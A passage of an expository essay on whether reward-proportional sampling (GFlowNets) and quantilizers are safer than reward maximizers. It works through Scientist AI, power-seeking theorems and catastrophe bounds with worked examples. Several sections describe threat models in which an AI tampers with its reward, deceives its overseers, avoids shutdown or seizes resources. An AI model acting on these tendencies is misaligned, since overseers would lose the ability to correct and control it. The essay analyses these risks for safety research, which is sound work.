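Adding the logarithm of the backward probability to the reward at each step corrects the problem. Both routes to the room and guests then score ln 4 + ln(1/2) = ln 2, the weights become 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the plan's share returns to 4/8. Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues proved in 2024 that the best policy under this corrected reward is the GFlowNet's own policy. Deleu and colleagues generalized the result and showed that the trajectory balance loss is equivalent to path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. A system that writes text from left to right needs no correction, because each text has only one route.

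The equivalence lets developers train proportional samplers with the tools they already use for large models. One of these is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which improves a system in small steps by raising the probability of choices that did better than expected. The original GFlowNet paper reported poor results with PPO. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues attribute those results to leaving out the backward-probability correction and the entropy bonus. Without them, the best policy is to produce the highest-reward object every time. When they restored both, PPO learned faster and from less data than the standard GFlowNet losses on benchmarks ranging from synthetic problems to molecules.

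That history also shows a risk in relying on proportional sampling for safety. The same algorithm trains a sampler if the objective includes a couple of terms and a maximizer if it doesn't, and a programmer could leave those terms out by mistake.

### Why it might be safer than maximizing

The best argument for proportional sampling as a safety measure is that small errors in the score change its choices only slightly. Suppose two plans should score 1.00 and 0.99, but the proxy gives the worse one 1.01, about 2% too high. A maximizer switches from always choosing the better plan to always choosing the worse one, while a proportional sampler raises the worse plan's probability from 49.7% to 50.2%.

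This holds for any number of plans. Say that the proxy gives each plan a score within a fraction δ of the score it deserves, so that each reward lies between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times its correct value. The total Z must lie within the same limits. The probability of any plan, or of any group of plans, can then rise by a factor of at most

(1 + δ)/(1 − δ)

With errors of up to 5%, the factor is about 1.11. If sampling with correct scores would cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 draws, sampling with the flawed scores would cause one at most about 1.11 times in 1,000.

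Quantilizers are less smooth, because a tiny change in a plan's score can greatly change how often they choose it. Suppose a plan has a probability of 0.001 under γ and q is 0.01. The quantilizer chooses the plan 10% of the time if its score is just above the cut-off, and never if it is just below. The quantilizer's cost bound holds in both cases, but its behaviour is harder to predict from the scores.

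Proportional sampling also limits the effect of a single bad score when there are plenty of decent alternatives. In the running example with 10,000 plans, suppose there is only one catastrophic plan with the mistaken reward of 100, instead of ten. The remaining plans have a total reward of 2,250, so the sampler chooses the catastrophic plan in 100/2,350, or about 4%, of draws. A maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it only 0.1% of the time if γ gives it a tenth of the probability it gave the original ten, but this requires a γ that can be trusted.

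In the earlier text generator example, a maximizer always produces the worst output, which has an acceptability of 0.4. Sampling the three outputs in proportion to their rewards raises the average acceptability to about 0.63. However, the generator on its own, with no reward, averages about 0.74, because it produces the worst output only 2% of the time, compared with 37% for the proportional sampler.

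The smoothness argument is sound only for small relative errors. A plan that deserves a score of zero but gets 100 exceeds any such limit, and a proxy is likely to make errors that large on catastrophic plans. Without a reference distribution, the rule does not limit how much probability those plans can receive.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the original GFlowNet paper, has since made a much broader case against building systems that maximize reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that designers can't list every behaviour they would find unacceptable, and that a more capable maximizer is better at finding the ones they left out. For example, an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might calculate that eliminating all life is the surest way.

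They also argue that a maximizer has reason to take control of the reward itself. A bear cub will do tricks for fish, but a grown grizzly can just take the fish. Similarly, an AI could overwrite the computer memory where its reward is stored. The paper cites a 2022 result by Michael Cohen and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, such tampering is the best policy for long-term reward. People would presumably try to stop it, so the AI would also have reason to deceive them and avoid being switched off.

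Their alternative, called Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could account for the data. Another part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over those theories. Proportional sampling comes in because the world model should draw each theory with its Bayesian posterior probability, which is proportional to

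(prior probability of the theory) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

The second factor is the theory's likelihood. If a GFlowNet uses this product as its reward, it learns to sample from the posterior.

The paper claims that sampling in proportion to reward makes a system safer by keeping it from becoming overconfident. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action an 80% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it no chance. Averaging them with equal weight puts the risk at 40%. A system that had settled on the second theory would report no risk. The paper likens this to the difference between reward maximization, which can settle on any one high-reward policy, and reward matching, which tries to find all the ways of getting a high reward.

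The paper claims a guarantee about accuracy. When the GFlowNet loss is exactly zero, the system gives the correct posterior probabilities, and more computing power brings it closer to them. For a sampler of plans, the same convergence would only ensure that it chose each plan x with probability R(x)/Z. In the running example, a perfectly trained sampler still picks a catastrophic plan 31% of the time.

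The paper warns that if people ask the system for action plans, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization", with similar dangers. As remedies, it proposes asking questions about a hypothetical world in which the AI's answer has no effect, and adding a guardrail, a separate check that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

The proposal comes closest to sampling plans by a task score in its method for designing scientific experiments. A GFlowNet would be more likely to propose experiments that are likely to reveal more about the competing theories. But a dangerous experiment can be very informative, and Bengio and colleagues rely on the guardrail, not the sampling method, to reject it.

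### A later safety theorem

A July 2026 paper from Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, contains a formal safety bound. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse a system that takes a question and returns a probability. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

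P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × D

If we sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, D is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply the fraction in any band. The overall fraction of dangerous predictors after training can't exceed C × D, whatever mixture of bands training ends up in.

They argue that D is tiny, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that can do widespread damage only if its guardrail makes 10,000 separate mistakes, 100 for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and neither C nor D can be calculated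 directly in practice.

The theorem is about which predictor comes out of training, so it doesn't bound the plans that a proportional sampler chooses, even if both numbers are small. The paper excludes agents built on top of the predictor. The theorem also requires that training never reward a predictor for the actual or predicted consequences of using its answers. Training a sampler to favour plans that are predicted to make more money would break that requirement. Neither the 2025 paper nor the 2026 paper claims a bound on catastrophe for action plans sampled using an arbitrary reward.

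### When the reward already contains a reference distribution

The GFlowNet formula is the same for theories and plans, but the rewards are very different. For plans, the reward is a task score, which measures how well a plan does at something, such as making money. For theories, the reward is a prior multiplied by a likelihood. The prior is already a probability distribution over everything the system might choose, so it serves as γ, and the likelihood only reweights it. The posterior is therefore a reward-tilted distribution, as defined earlier.

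In the Scientist AI proposal, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that theories with a hidden agenda will be rare, since describing the agenda takes extra bits. Even if a theory with ten extra bits fit the data ten times better, it would have only about 1% of the shorter theory's weight. A task score has no such penalty. If a hidden harmful step multiplies a plan's score by ten, the sampler is ten times as likely to choose the plan with the step as the same plan without it.

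The likelihood also can't exceed 1 when the data have a finite number of possible values, because it is the probability of the recorded data under a theory. A bound on sampling successful plans starts from this limit and a prior that people trust. A task score has no such limit and can be as large as the proxy's errors make it.

A reference distribution isn't necessarily a trusted one, however. Preferring short descriptions is sensible for judging theories, because simple theories that fit the data are often right, but it works poorly for plans, because a harmful plan such as "seize the power grid" can also be short. Someone could still use a Scientist AI for planning by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The 2025 paper lists this as one way people could turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The system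 would then sample plans by how well they fit the goal, and its prior would favor likely or simple plans whether or not they were safe.

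## The case that selecting successful plans is dangerous under either rule

Quantilizers and proportional samplers both make high-scoring plans more likely. If nearly every plan that scores well on a hard task is dangerous, choosing among those plans at random does little to reduce the danger. Some AI safety researchers think this is true of the most ambitious goals, so they attribute the danger to the successful plans rather than to the rule that picks one.

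### A random plan that succeeds

Rob Bensinger argued in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that carrying out a random plan that achieves some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast working copy of a human brain on a computer, would very probably kill everyone. The plan is drawn from all the plans that someone could write in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely, and all anyone knows about it is that it would achieve the goal.

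A plan that achieves something this hard usually has to acquire knowledge and technology that could also do great harm. It is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes threats, which helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Human bodies and the food, water and air that people need are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger's claim covers the vast majority of successful plans. Bensinger suggests that it seems counterintuitive because almost every impressive plan we have seen came from other humans, who largely share our values and ways of thinking.

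The argument doesn't depend on how a system picks its plan. Suppose the reward is 1 for plans that achieve the goal and 0 for all others. A proportional sampler then picks each successful plan with equal probability, so if 99% of successful plans are lethal, it picks a lethal plan 99% of the time. A maximizer that breaks ties at random does the same, and so does a quantilizer if its base distribution γ gives every plan equal probability and q is no larger than the fraction of plans that succeed.

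A defender of quantilizers would reject that choice of γ. Careful people who want to copy a brain run experiments and apply for grants, and they seldom plan to eliminate their rivals. Suppose γ gives harmless successful plans a combined probability of 1 in 10,000 and lethal successful plans 1 in 10 million. Lethal plans then make up only about 0.1% of γ's successes, even if they far outnumber the harmless ones in a list of all possible plans. Bensinger grants that a safe system might draw from a much narrower space of plans that are still powerful enough to succeed, but he thinks this would take cognitive machinery that nobody knows how to build.

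Someone defending proportional sampling can't give this answer, because the rule has no γ. They have to argue that a smaller share of successful plans is lethal than Bensinger believes, or find a way to lower the reward when a plan does harm.

### Do lethal plans outnumber harmless ones?

In the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader doubted that lethal plans would dominate a distribution that favours short plans. A plan that seizes every available resource can go wrong in many small ways and still work, so it has many successful variants. But a plan to take over the world and then copy a brain may take longer to write down than a plan that only copies a brain. If the takeover adds 20 bits, each variant has about a millionth of the weight. There would have to be about a million times as many variants to make up for that, and nobody knows how to count them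 for a real goal.

The case is stronger for a system that maximizes the probability of success. Suppose a harmless plan works 90% of the time, and a takeover plan that seizes resources first works 99% of the time. A maximizer always chooses the takeover plan. A proportional sampler that uses the probability of success as its reward is only 1.1 times as likely to choose the takeover plan as the harmless one. With a very hard goal, the harmless plan might work once in 1,000 attempts and the takeover plan half the time, and the sampler would be 500 times as likely to choose the takeover plan. Proportional sampling therefore looks much better on goals that harmless plans can achieve fairly reliably.

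Other replies concern the step from random plans to real AI systems. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that neither randomly sampled plans nor the plans of brilliant humans are a good approximation of such systems, but believes that current machine learning is heading towards systems that resemble the random plans more. Quintin Pope objected that one can describe any training process as random sampling under some prior. The argument therefore needs to specify the prior and explain how it differs from the one behind human learning. Pope added that networks trained on human data pick up some human-like tendencies. A participant more sympathetic to Bensinger suggested the narrower claim that human plans come from a distribution shaped by biology and culture, influences that large neural networks will lack.

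Bensinger doesn't think that training a system to imitate people solves the problem, since a system can predict humans without being like one, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. One reader of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* replied that people could ask such a system how a human would achieve the goal and then follow that plan. The plans a human would probably use are very different from the set of all plans that would work, so Bensinger would need a separate argument that they are dangerous. The reader's proposal is close to the case for a quantilizer, and it requires the system's predictions to be accurate even for goals that no human has achieved.

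### Retargetable rules

It is hard to test claims about what most successful plans are like, but a related claim about options has been proved. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal can switch its choice from one group of outcomes to another. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

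Milder rules have the same tendency. A Boltzmann rule chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e^(utility/T), where the temperature T controls how random the choice is. The table gives Pac-Man's chance of staying alive. The first three rows are Turner and Tadepalli's results, and the others come from applying the rules compared here to the same example. Each column covers two of the six assignments.

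| Rule | Dying has utility 0 | Dying has utility 5 | Dying has utility 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann rule, T = 1 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Satisficer, threshold of 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Proportional sampler | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/3, equal probabilities under γ | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5, dying has probability 0.98 under γ | 4% | 2% | 0% |

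The theorem generalizes this count. Suppose that whenever a rule favours the smaller group of outcomes, there are n ways to rearrange the utilities so that it favours the larger group, and that no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then the rule favours the larger group under at least n times as many utility assignments as the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because swapping the utility of dying with that of either fruit makes a maximizer stay alive. If survival led to 500 times as many outcomes as death, a maximizer would prefer survival under at least 500 times as many reward functions.

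Turner and Tadepalli connect this to power because an agent with more power can reach more outcomes, and a dead or deactivated agent can reach hardly any. Their result for Boltzmann rules also covers proportional sampling as long as every reward is positive, because setting the utility to ln R and T to 1 gives e^(ln R) = R, which makes the two rules identical.

In each of the first five rows of the table, the average chance of survival is two thirds, the same as it would be under a rule that ignored the utilities and picked an outcome at random. The average depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side. Maximizing therefore doesn't create the tendency, and milder selection alone isn't enough to remove it.

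The last row differs because of its γ. Turner and Tadepalli define quantilizers for any γ, but prove their result only for a γ that gives every outcome the same probability. In the last row, γ gives the two fruits a combined probability of 0.02, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 stays alive at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the time, whatever the utilities. If dying stands for letting people switch the system off, this quantilizer nearly always lets them, because dying has a probability of 0.98 under γ. The protection disappears if q is too small. If each fruit has a probability of 0.01 under γ, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same survival figures as the maximizer.

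The theorem therefore doesn't cover quantilizers with an informative γ, which are the ones their defenders have in mind. It does cover proportional sampling, which treats two plans differently only if their rewards differ. Defenders of proportional sampling can best reply that designers don't arrange rewards at random, so the fact that most arrangements favour keeping options open doesn't make the one they chose likely to do so.

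Turner and Tadepalli also suspect that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much more and could learn to pursue many different goals. If they're right, the flexibility that makes a system useful would also make the theorem apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build an unaligned AI that seeks power. They also acknowledge that an aligned system might have good reason to keep itself running.

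Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to recent theorems of this kind. The Pac-Man example shows one gap, because Pac-Man keeps his options open by avoiding a ghost, which takes nothing from anyone else. A conclusion about catastrophe requires further evidence that an AI would keep its options open by harming people.

### A quantilizer as an optimizer with few bits

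The earlier criticism that quantilizing merely caps the length of a system's output comes from a proof that a quantilizer achieves about as much as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its plan in about log₂(1/q) bits.

If γ works like a random draw over computer programs, the best plan with an n-bit description has a probability of at least 2^−(n+c), where c is a fixed overhead. When q is 2^−(n+c), the quantilizer's top slice is full by the time it reaches this plan, so every plan it can draw scores at least as well as this one. The quantilizer therefore does at least as well as the limited optimizer.

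The optimizer can also match the quantilizer. Suppose a pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of draws from γ. About one in every 1/q draws comes from the top fraction q, and the chance that none of the first 10/q draws does is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. The optimizer can identify the first plan from the top fraction by its number in the list. This takes a few bits more than log₂(1/q), plus a fixed number of bits to describe the generator.

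A short message can still be dangerous if something outside the AI supplies the rest of the plan. For example, a few bits might be enough to pick out a short program that makes a computer carry out a much longer plan. According to this objection, if restricting an AI's output isn't safe enough, quantilizing isn't either.

A defender of quantilizers would again reject the assumption about γ, because the first half of the proof fails when γ describes human behaviour. The second half still holds, but the fixed overhead has to include a complete model of human behaviour. The optimizer then chooses from a list of things people might do, which restricts it much more than a limit on length does.

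For example, suppose people control a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 that starts from an accurate model of their behaviour will always succeed, because it samples from the top quarter of γ and successful attempts make up the top half. It acts like an imitator of those people that gets two bits of luck from a powerful optimizer. That is enough to make good coffee every time, but too little to make the imitator do something that people almost never do.

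A proportional sampler has no q to limit its bits of choice. In the example with 10,000 plans, it makes each catastrophic plan about 308 times as likely as an even draw would, or about 8.3 bits. If the proxy overrated those plans even more, both figures would rise without anyone deciding to raise them.

### Power and danger rise together

A γ based on human behaviour may still contain dangerous plans, and selecting for better results can make those plans more likely to be chosen. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines asking a language model to describe how a good person would accomplish some task. Even this request may produce a plan from a simulated person who only thinks of themselves as good. Asking for an extremely capable person should produce better plans, but those plans could also do more harm. For example, a simulated biologist might invent a very beneficial technology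 that happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

Taking the best of many answers selects answers that are less likely under γ. The model might simulate a biologist more brilliant than anyone alive, or an ordinary biologist having the best idea of their life. It might also simulate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. Jermyn therefore expects quantilizers to become more dangerous as they become more powerful.

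One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes improving the model's research gradually. People would ask only for the work of a fairly good biologist and feed the answers back into the model, so that what it produces as fairly good research improves over time. Jermyn grants that this might avoid a sudden jump from simulating humans to simulating a deceptive AI, but doesn't find it very comforting, because there could be a smooth path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

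A defender of quantilizers can accept that both probabilities rise and still think the trade is worthwhile. In the example with 10,000 plans, reducing q from 1 to 0.05 raises the chance of an excellent plan from 5% to 99.8% and the chance of catastrophe from 0.01% to 0.2%. Both increase twentyfold, but someone might gladly accept the added risk of catastrophe to make an excellent plan almost certain.

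The trade looks much worse for goals that people almost never achieve. Suppose that, under γ, safe plans that achieve the goal have a combined probability of one in a billion, and catastrophic plans that also score well have a combined probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that draws only from these plans picks a catastrophic one 99.9% of the time. Anyone who wants to use a quantilizer for such a goal has to believe that safe successes are more common under γ than dangerous ones. Bensinger's argument is a reason to doubt this, though a much weaker one for ordinary tasks.

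### What happens as optimization increases

Cross and colleagues, whose theorem about proxies with a single error appeared earlier, work with a general definition of an optimizer. It starts from a distribution p that gives every state of the world some probability. It also has an optimizing power k, which is 0 when the optimizer leaves p unchanged. As k grows, the expected proxy value never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to the states with the highest proxy value. One such optimizer, the Boltzmann optimizer, gives state x the probability

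p(x)e^(kg(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(kg(y))

where g is the proxy and the sum runs over all states. They call a proxy catastrophic if human value falls to its minimum as k grows without limit, for every starting distribution and every optimizer that meets the definition.

In the finite world, designers test the proxy and accept it if it disagrees with human values on at most a fraction β of states. When humans rate no state as perfect, a single error can make a proxy catastrophic, so in the four-state railway example a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β is 1/4 or more. A railway with 20 switches has over a million possible settings, so the test would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

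If humans do consider some states perfect, the test can be less strict. A catastrophic proxy must score every perfect state too low, since an optimizer could otherwise choose one, and must also score at least one bad state too high. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, its scores must be wrong for at least 100 states. A test that allows errors on fewer than 10% of states would therefore exclude every catastrophic proxy, provided that human values take at least three different levels.

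The definition involves unlimited optimizing power, which neither a quantilizer with a fixed q nor a proportional sampler with a fixed reward exponent has. The railway example, where the proxy scores the crash 1.0 instead of 0, shows how much this difference matters. The table applies the Boltzmann optimizer to two invented starting distributions. The first makes all four states equally likely. The second is a trusted distribution that gives a probability of 0.01% to the crash, 50% to both trains going straight, 30% to the better single turn and 19.99% to the worse one.

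| Optimizing power k | Crash, equal start | Crash, trusted start | Human value, trusted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.01% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.05% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 2.9% | 0.87 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 81% | 0.17 |

With enough optimization, the trains crash from either starting point, as the theorem implies. But from the trusted starting point, moderate optimization first brings a real improvement. A quantilizer with the same trusted distribution and q = 0.1 would crash the trains 0.1% of the time and otherwise send both straight ahead.

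The proportional sampler also avoids the theorem, but it isn't safe here. The plan that causes a crash has a proxy value of 1.0, and the four values add up to 3.0, so the sampler picks that plan one time in three. Choosing uniformly at random would pick it only one time in four.

Cross and colleagues see their results as a reason to develop designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers. They worry that a maximizer could resist correction once people discovered an error in its values, and suggest that a quantilizer might be easier to redirect. They also point out that finding the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require a prior over the proxies that training produces. Choosing a prior that favours simple proxies wouldn't be enough, because the probability could change greatly with the language used to measure simplicity.

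### How much restraint is enough

Marklund and colleagues give a separate reason to expect a maximizer's proxy to fail. They prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely. In their coding example, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and if the agent can't bring that outcome about, the proxy would have to identify millions or billions of alternatives. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and they argue that the amount of information needed could still be impractically large.

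Random behaviour is safe in their model. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor. This is consistent with Bensinger's argument, because his random plan comes only from plans that succeed at something very hard, and almost no random behaviour does. A quantilizer that started from random motor commands would need an extremely small q to do anything useful, and at that q it would be selecting from the plans that worry Bensinger.

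Between random behaviour and maximization, Marklund and colleagues prove that there can be a useful middle. They start from P₀, an even spread over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. The agent then chooses the distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where λ sets the optimization pressure. However little information designers can provide about the true reward, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires that some of the policies in P₀ can turn out better than others.

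This is the most favourable of these results for proportional sampling. If all policies look equally good in advance, P₀ spreads its probability evenly over them, and the solution is to choose each policy with probability proportional to e^(λ × expected proxy reward). That is a proportional sampler with an exponential reward, and it doesn't start from human behaviour. Its defenders can therefore argue that proportional sampling doesn't have to be harmful when the proxy is poor. However, the theorem is about average value, not the probability of a catastrophe, and the baseline it improves on is a robot lying on the floor. It also doesn't specify which λ to use, and a λ that is too large makes the sampler behave like a maximizer.

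## Is there a bound without a trusted reference distribution?

A reward-proportional sampler with no reference distribution has a bound on its chance of catastrophe, but the bound is relative to a random draw from all possible plans, and nobody has reason to trust such a draw. None of the GFlowNet papers named so far states this bound, but it follows in a few lines from the definition of reward-proportional sampling.

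### A bound relative to the uniform distribution

Suppose there are N plans, of which C are catastrophic. The sampler chooses each plan with probability R(x)/Z, so its chance of catastrophe is the catastrophic plans' share of all the reward:

P(catastrophe) = (total reward of the C catastrophic plans)/Z

If R_max is the highest reward of any plan and R_mean is the average, the top of the fraction is at most C × R_max, and the bottom is exactly N × R_mean. Therefore

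P(catastrophe) ≤ (R_max/R_mean) × (C/N)

C/N is the chance of catastrophe under the uniform distribution over plans. R_max/R_mean is the largest density ratio between the sampler and that distribution. The bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, γ(catastrophe)/q, with the uniform distribution in place of γ and R_mean/R_max in place of q.

In the example with 10,000 plans, the multiplier is 100/0.325, or about 308, as found earlier. Catastrophic plans make up 0.1% of the list, and 308 × 0.1% is 30.8%. That equals the sampler's actual chance of catastrophe, because every catastrophic plan has the highest possible reward.

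A sampler that seems to have no reference distribution therefore has a hidden one. Designers also don't control the sampler's multiplier. With a quantilizer, setting q = 0.01 guarantees that γ's risk is multiplied by at most 100, whatever the rewards are. The sampler's multiplier depends on the highest reward of any plan, including plans nobody has looked at. In the example, 1,000 independent random draws would miss all ten catastrophic plans about 37% of the time. In those cases, the designers would see a highest reward of 5 and an average of about 0.23, and would estimate the multiplier at 22 when it is actually 308.

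The proportional sampler also gains little from this risk. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.00325 would have the same multiplier and the same 30.8% chance of catastrophe, but all its other draws would be excellent plans. The proportional sampler chooses an excellent plan only 14% of the time and an idle or ordinary one 55% of the time, as one would expect from Taylor's optimality theorem.

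### Why a trusted distribution gives no protection

People might still hope that the sampler inherits some safety from a trusted γ that it doesn't use. Relative to γ, its density ratio is

π(x)/γ(x) = R(x)/(Z × γ(x))

This ratio has no upper bound, because γ(x) can be arbitrarily close to zero while R(x) stays high. In the running example, γ gives each catastrophic plan a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the sampler gives it about 1 in 32, a ratio of about 3,080.

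Now suppose the human operators become much more careful, so that all ten catastrophic plans together have a probability of one in a billion under γ. The risk from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 falls from 1% to one in 10 million. The proportional sampler still picks a catastrophic plan 31% of the time, and its density ratio for each one rises to about 308 million.

The ratio stays at or below some limit B only if every plan x satisfies R(x) ≤ B × Z × γ(x). The proxy would therefore have to give low rewards to everything that careful people almost never do. A proxy that good would already contain most of the information in γ, and designers use quantilizers because they don't expect to have one.

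### Rare plans and rare successes

The uniform distribution might seem safe enough, since a plan drawn at random from all possible plans usually achieves nothing, like the untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor. But the same fact makes the multiplier large. Suppose a plan gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and a fraction s of all plans succeed. The average reward is then s, the multiplier is 1/s, and

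P(catastrophe) ≤ (C/N)/s

If one plan in a trillion is catastrophic, a random draw is extremely safe. But if only ten plans in a trillion succeed, the bound on the sampler's chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the sampler reaches it if the catastrophic plan is one of the ten. The bound is low only when catastrophic plans are rare compared with successful ones. Harder goals have fewer successful plans, so the multiplier grows with the difficulty of the task. Bensinger's argument about random successful plans is a claim about the ratio of catastrophic plans to successful ones.

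### What counts as one plan

The uniform distribution also depends on how someone writes the list of plans. Suppose each of the ten catastrophic plans comes in ten variants that differ only in wording and have the same reward of 100. Their total reward rises from 1,000 to 10,000, and the sampler's chance of catastrophe rises from 31% to 10,000/12,250, or about 82%. Only the level of detail in the list has changed. If each excellent plan came in ten variants instead, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 14%.

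A γ modelled on human behaviour doesn't have this problem. If people follow a plan once in 100,000 cases, the ten ways of wording it have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, so the quantilizer's risk stays the same.

Variants are easy to produce. A plan with ten steps that can go in any order has 3,628,800 orderings. GFlowNets correct for one form of this problem, where different routes lead to the same object. Bengio and colleagues point out that without this correction, large molecules would be exponentially more likely than small ones just because there are more ways to assemble them.

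However, the designers' encoding determines which objects count as the same. Two plans that send the same fraudulent email with different greetings are separate objects unless the encoding merges them. A plan with twenty irrelevant yes-or-no details has more than a million versions. Designers could merge all plans that have the same consequences, but they would have to predict the consequences first.

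*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al.) gives a small example of the same difficulty. One state has a reward of almost 1, and another appears to have a reward of 1 but really has a reward of 0. One action leads to the good state and all the others lead to the bad one. With 100 actions, a sampler that chooses actions in proportion to reward ends up in the bad state about 99% of the time, compared with about half the time if it chose between the two states instead. The paper uses the example to argue against softmax and ε-greedy, two common ways of adding randomness to an agent, both of which choose among actions.

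The difficulty returns when an agent chooses among whole policies. If many policies pass through the same state with a false high reward, they all score well because of it, and choosing randomly among them offers no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies an agent samples from to get their reward from separate sets of states. The agent must then estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they describe the procedure as unsuitable for practical use.

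### Infinitely many plans

If a plan can be a text of any length, there are infinitely many plans and no uniform distribution over them, because equal probabilities would sum to zero or infinity instead of 1. The proportional rule also fails if infinitely many plans have a reward of at least 0.1, because Z is then infinite and R(x)/Z is not a probability distribution.

Bengio and colleagues avoid this in *GFlowNet Foundations* by assuming a finite set of states. Everitt and colleagues also assume finitely many states and list infinite state sets as an open problem.

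Designers could set a maximum length, but then the result depends on the maximum. With a 26-letter alphabet, about 96% of all strings up to a given length have exactly that length, so doubling the limit would move almost all of a uniform reference distribution's probability to strings that the old limit excluded.

They could also reduce the reward of longer plans until Z becomes finite. If plans are strings of zeros and ones, there are 2ⁿ plans of length n. Multiplying each reward by 1/4ⁿ keeps Z finite as long as the original rewards have an upper limit. But the factors 1/4ⁿ add up to 1 over all the strings, so they form a probability distribution that favours short plans. The sampler now has an explicit reference distribution, and someone has to judge whether short plans are safe.

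When plans involve continuous quantities, the probabilities also depend on which quantity is sampled. Suppose a van has to travel 60 km in one to two hours, at a speed between 30 and 60 km/h, and every option has the same reward. If the sampler chooses a speed, the probability that the van goes faster than 45 km/h is one half. If it chooses a journey time, the probability is one third. Both versions describe the same set of trips, and the proportional rule gives no reason to prefer either.

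### Raising the reward exponent

People who use GFlowNets often consider it a defect that many decent plans can outweigh a single plan with a very high score. *QGFN* (2024) gives the example of two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors, each with a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a single reward of 100. A GFlowNet picks left and right equally often, although going right yields 100 times the reward. A search for molecules might have a million candidates with a reward of 0.9 and a dozen with a reward of 1. Plain proportional sampling would find one of the dozen about once in 75,000 draws.

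The usual remedy is to raise the reward exponent, β. *QGFN* describes β as typically much greater than 1, and its experiments use 3 for bit strings, 8 for RNA sequences and 32 for two molecule tasks. One baseline, whose β can be changed after training, uses 78. With β = 32, a molecule that scores 1 is about 29 times as likely to be sampled as one that scores 0.9.

The bound still applies with R^β in place of R, but its multiplier can grow very quickly. The table shows several exponents applied to the 10,000 plans.

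| Reward exponent | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with rewards capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 9.3% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 10.0% |

Squaring the reward is enough to make catastrophe almost certain. Rewards in the molecule tasks cover a much narrower range than in this example, so an exponent of 32 has a less extreme effect there. But it still weakens the argument that small errors in the score change the choices only slightly. In the earlier calculation, errors of up to 5% could multiply a plan's probability by at most 1.11. When β = 32, that limit rises to about 25, so a risk of one in 1,000 could become one in 40.

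A high exponent has practical costs too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks*, warn that it makes training unstable and can leave the sampler producing only a few kinds of object. They restrict the network to sets of building blocks that have scored well and keep changing the set so that no region stays out of reach. *QGFN* instead trains a second network to predict the reward that each step will lead to, and uses the predictions to make the sampler greedier. It tests three versions, and their settings would have the following effects on a single choice among the 10,000 plans, if the predictions were accurate:

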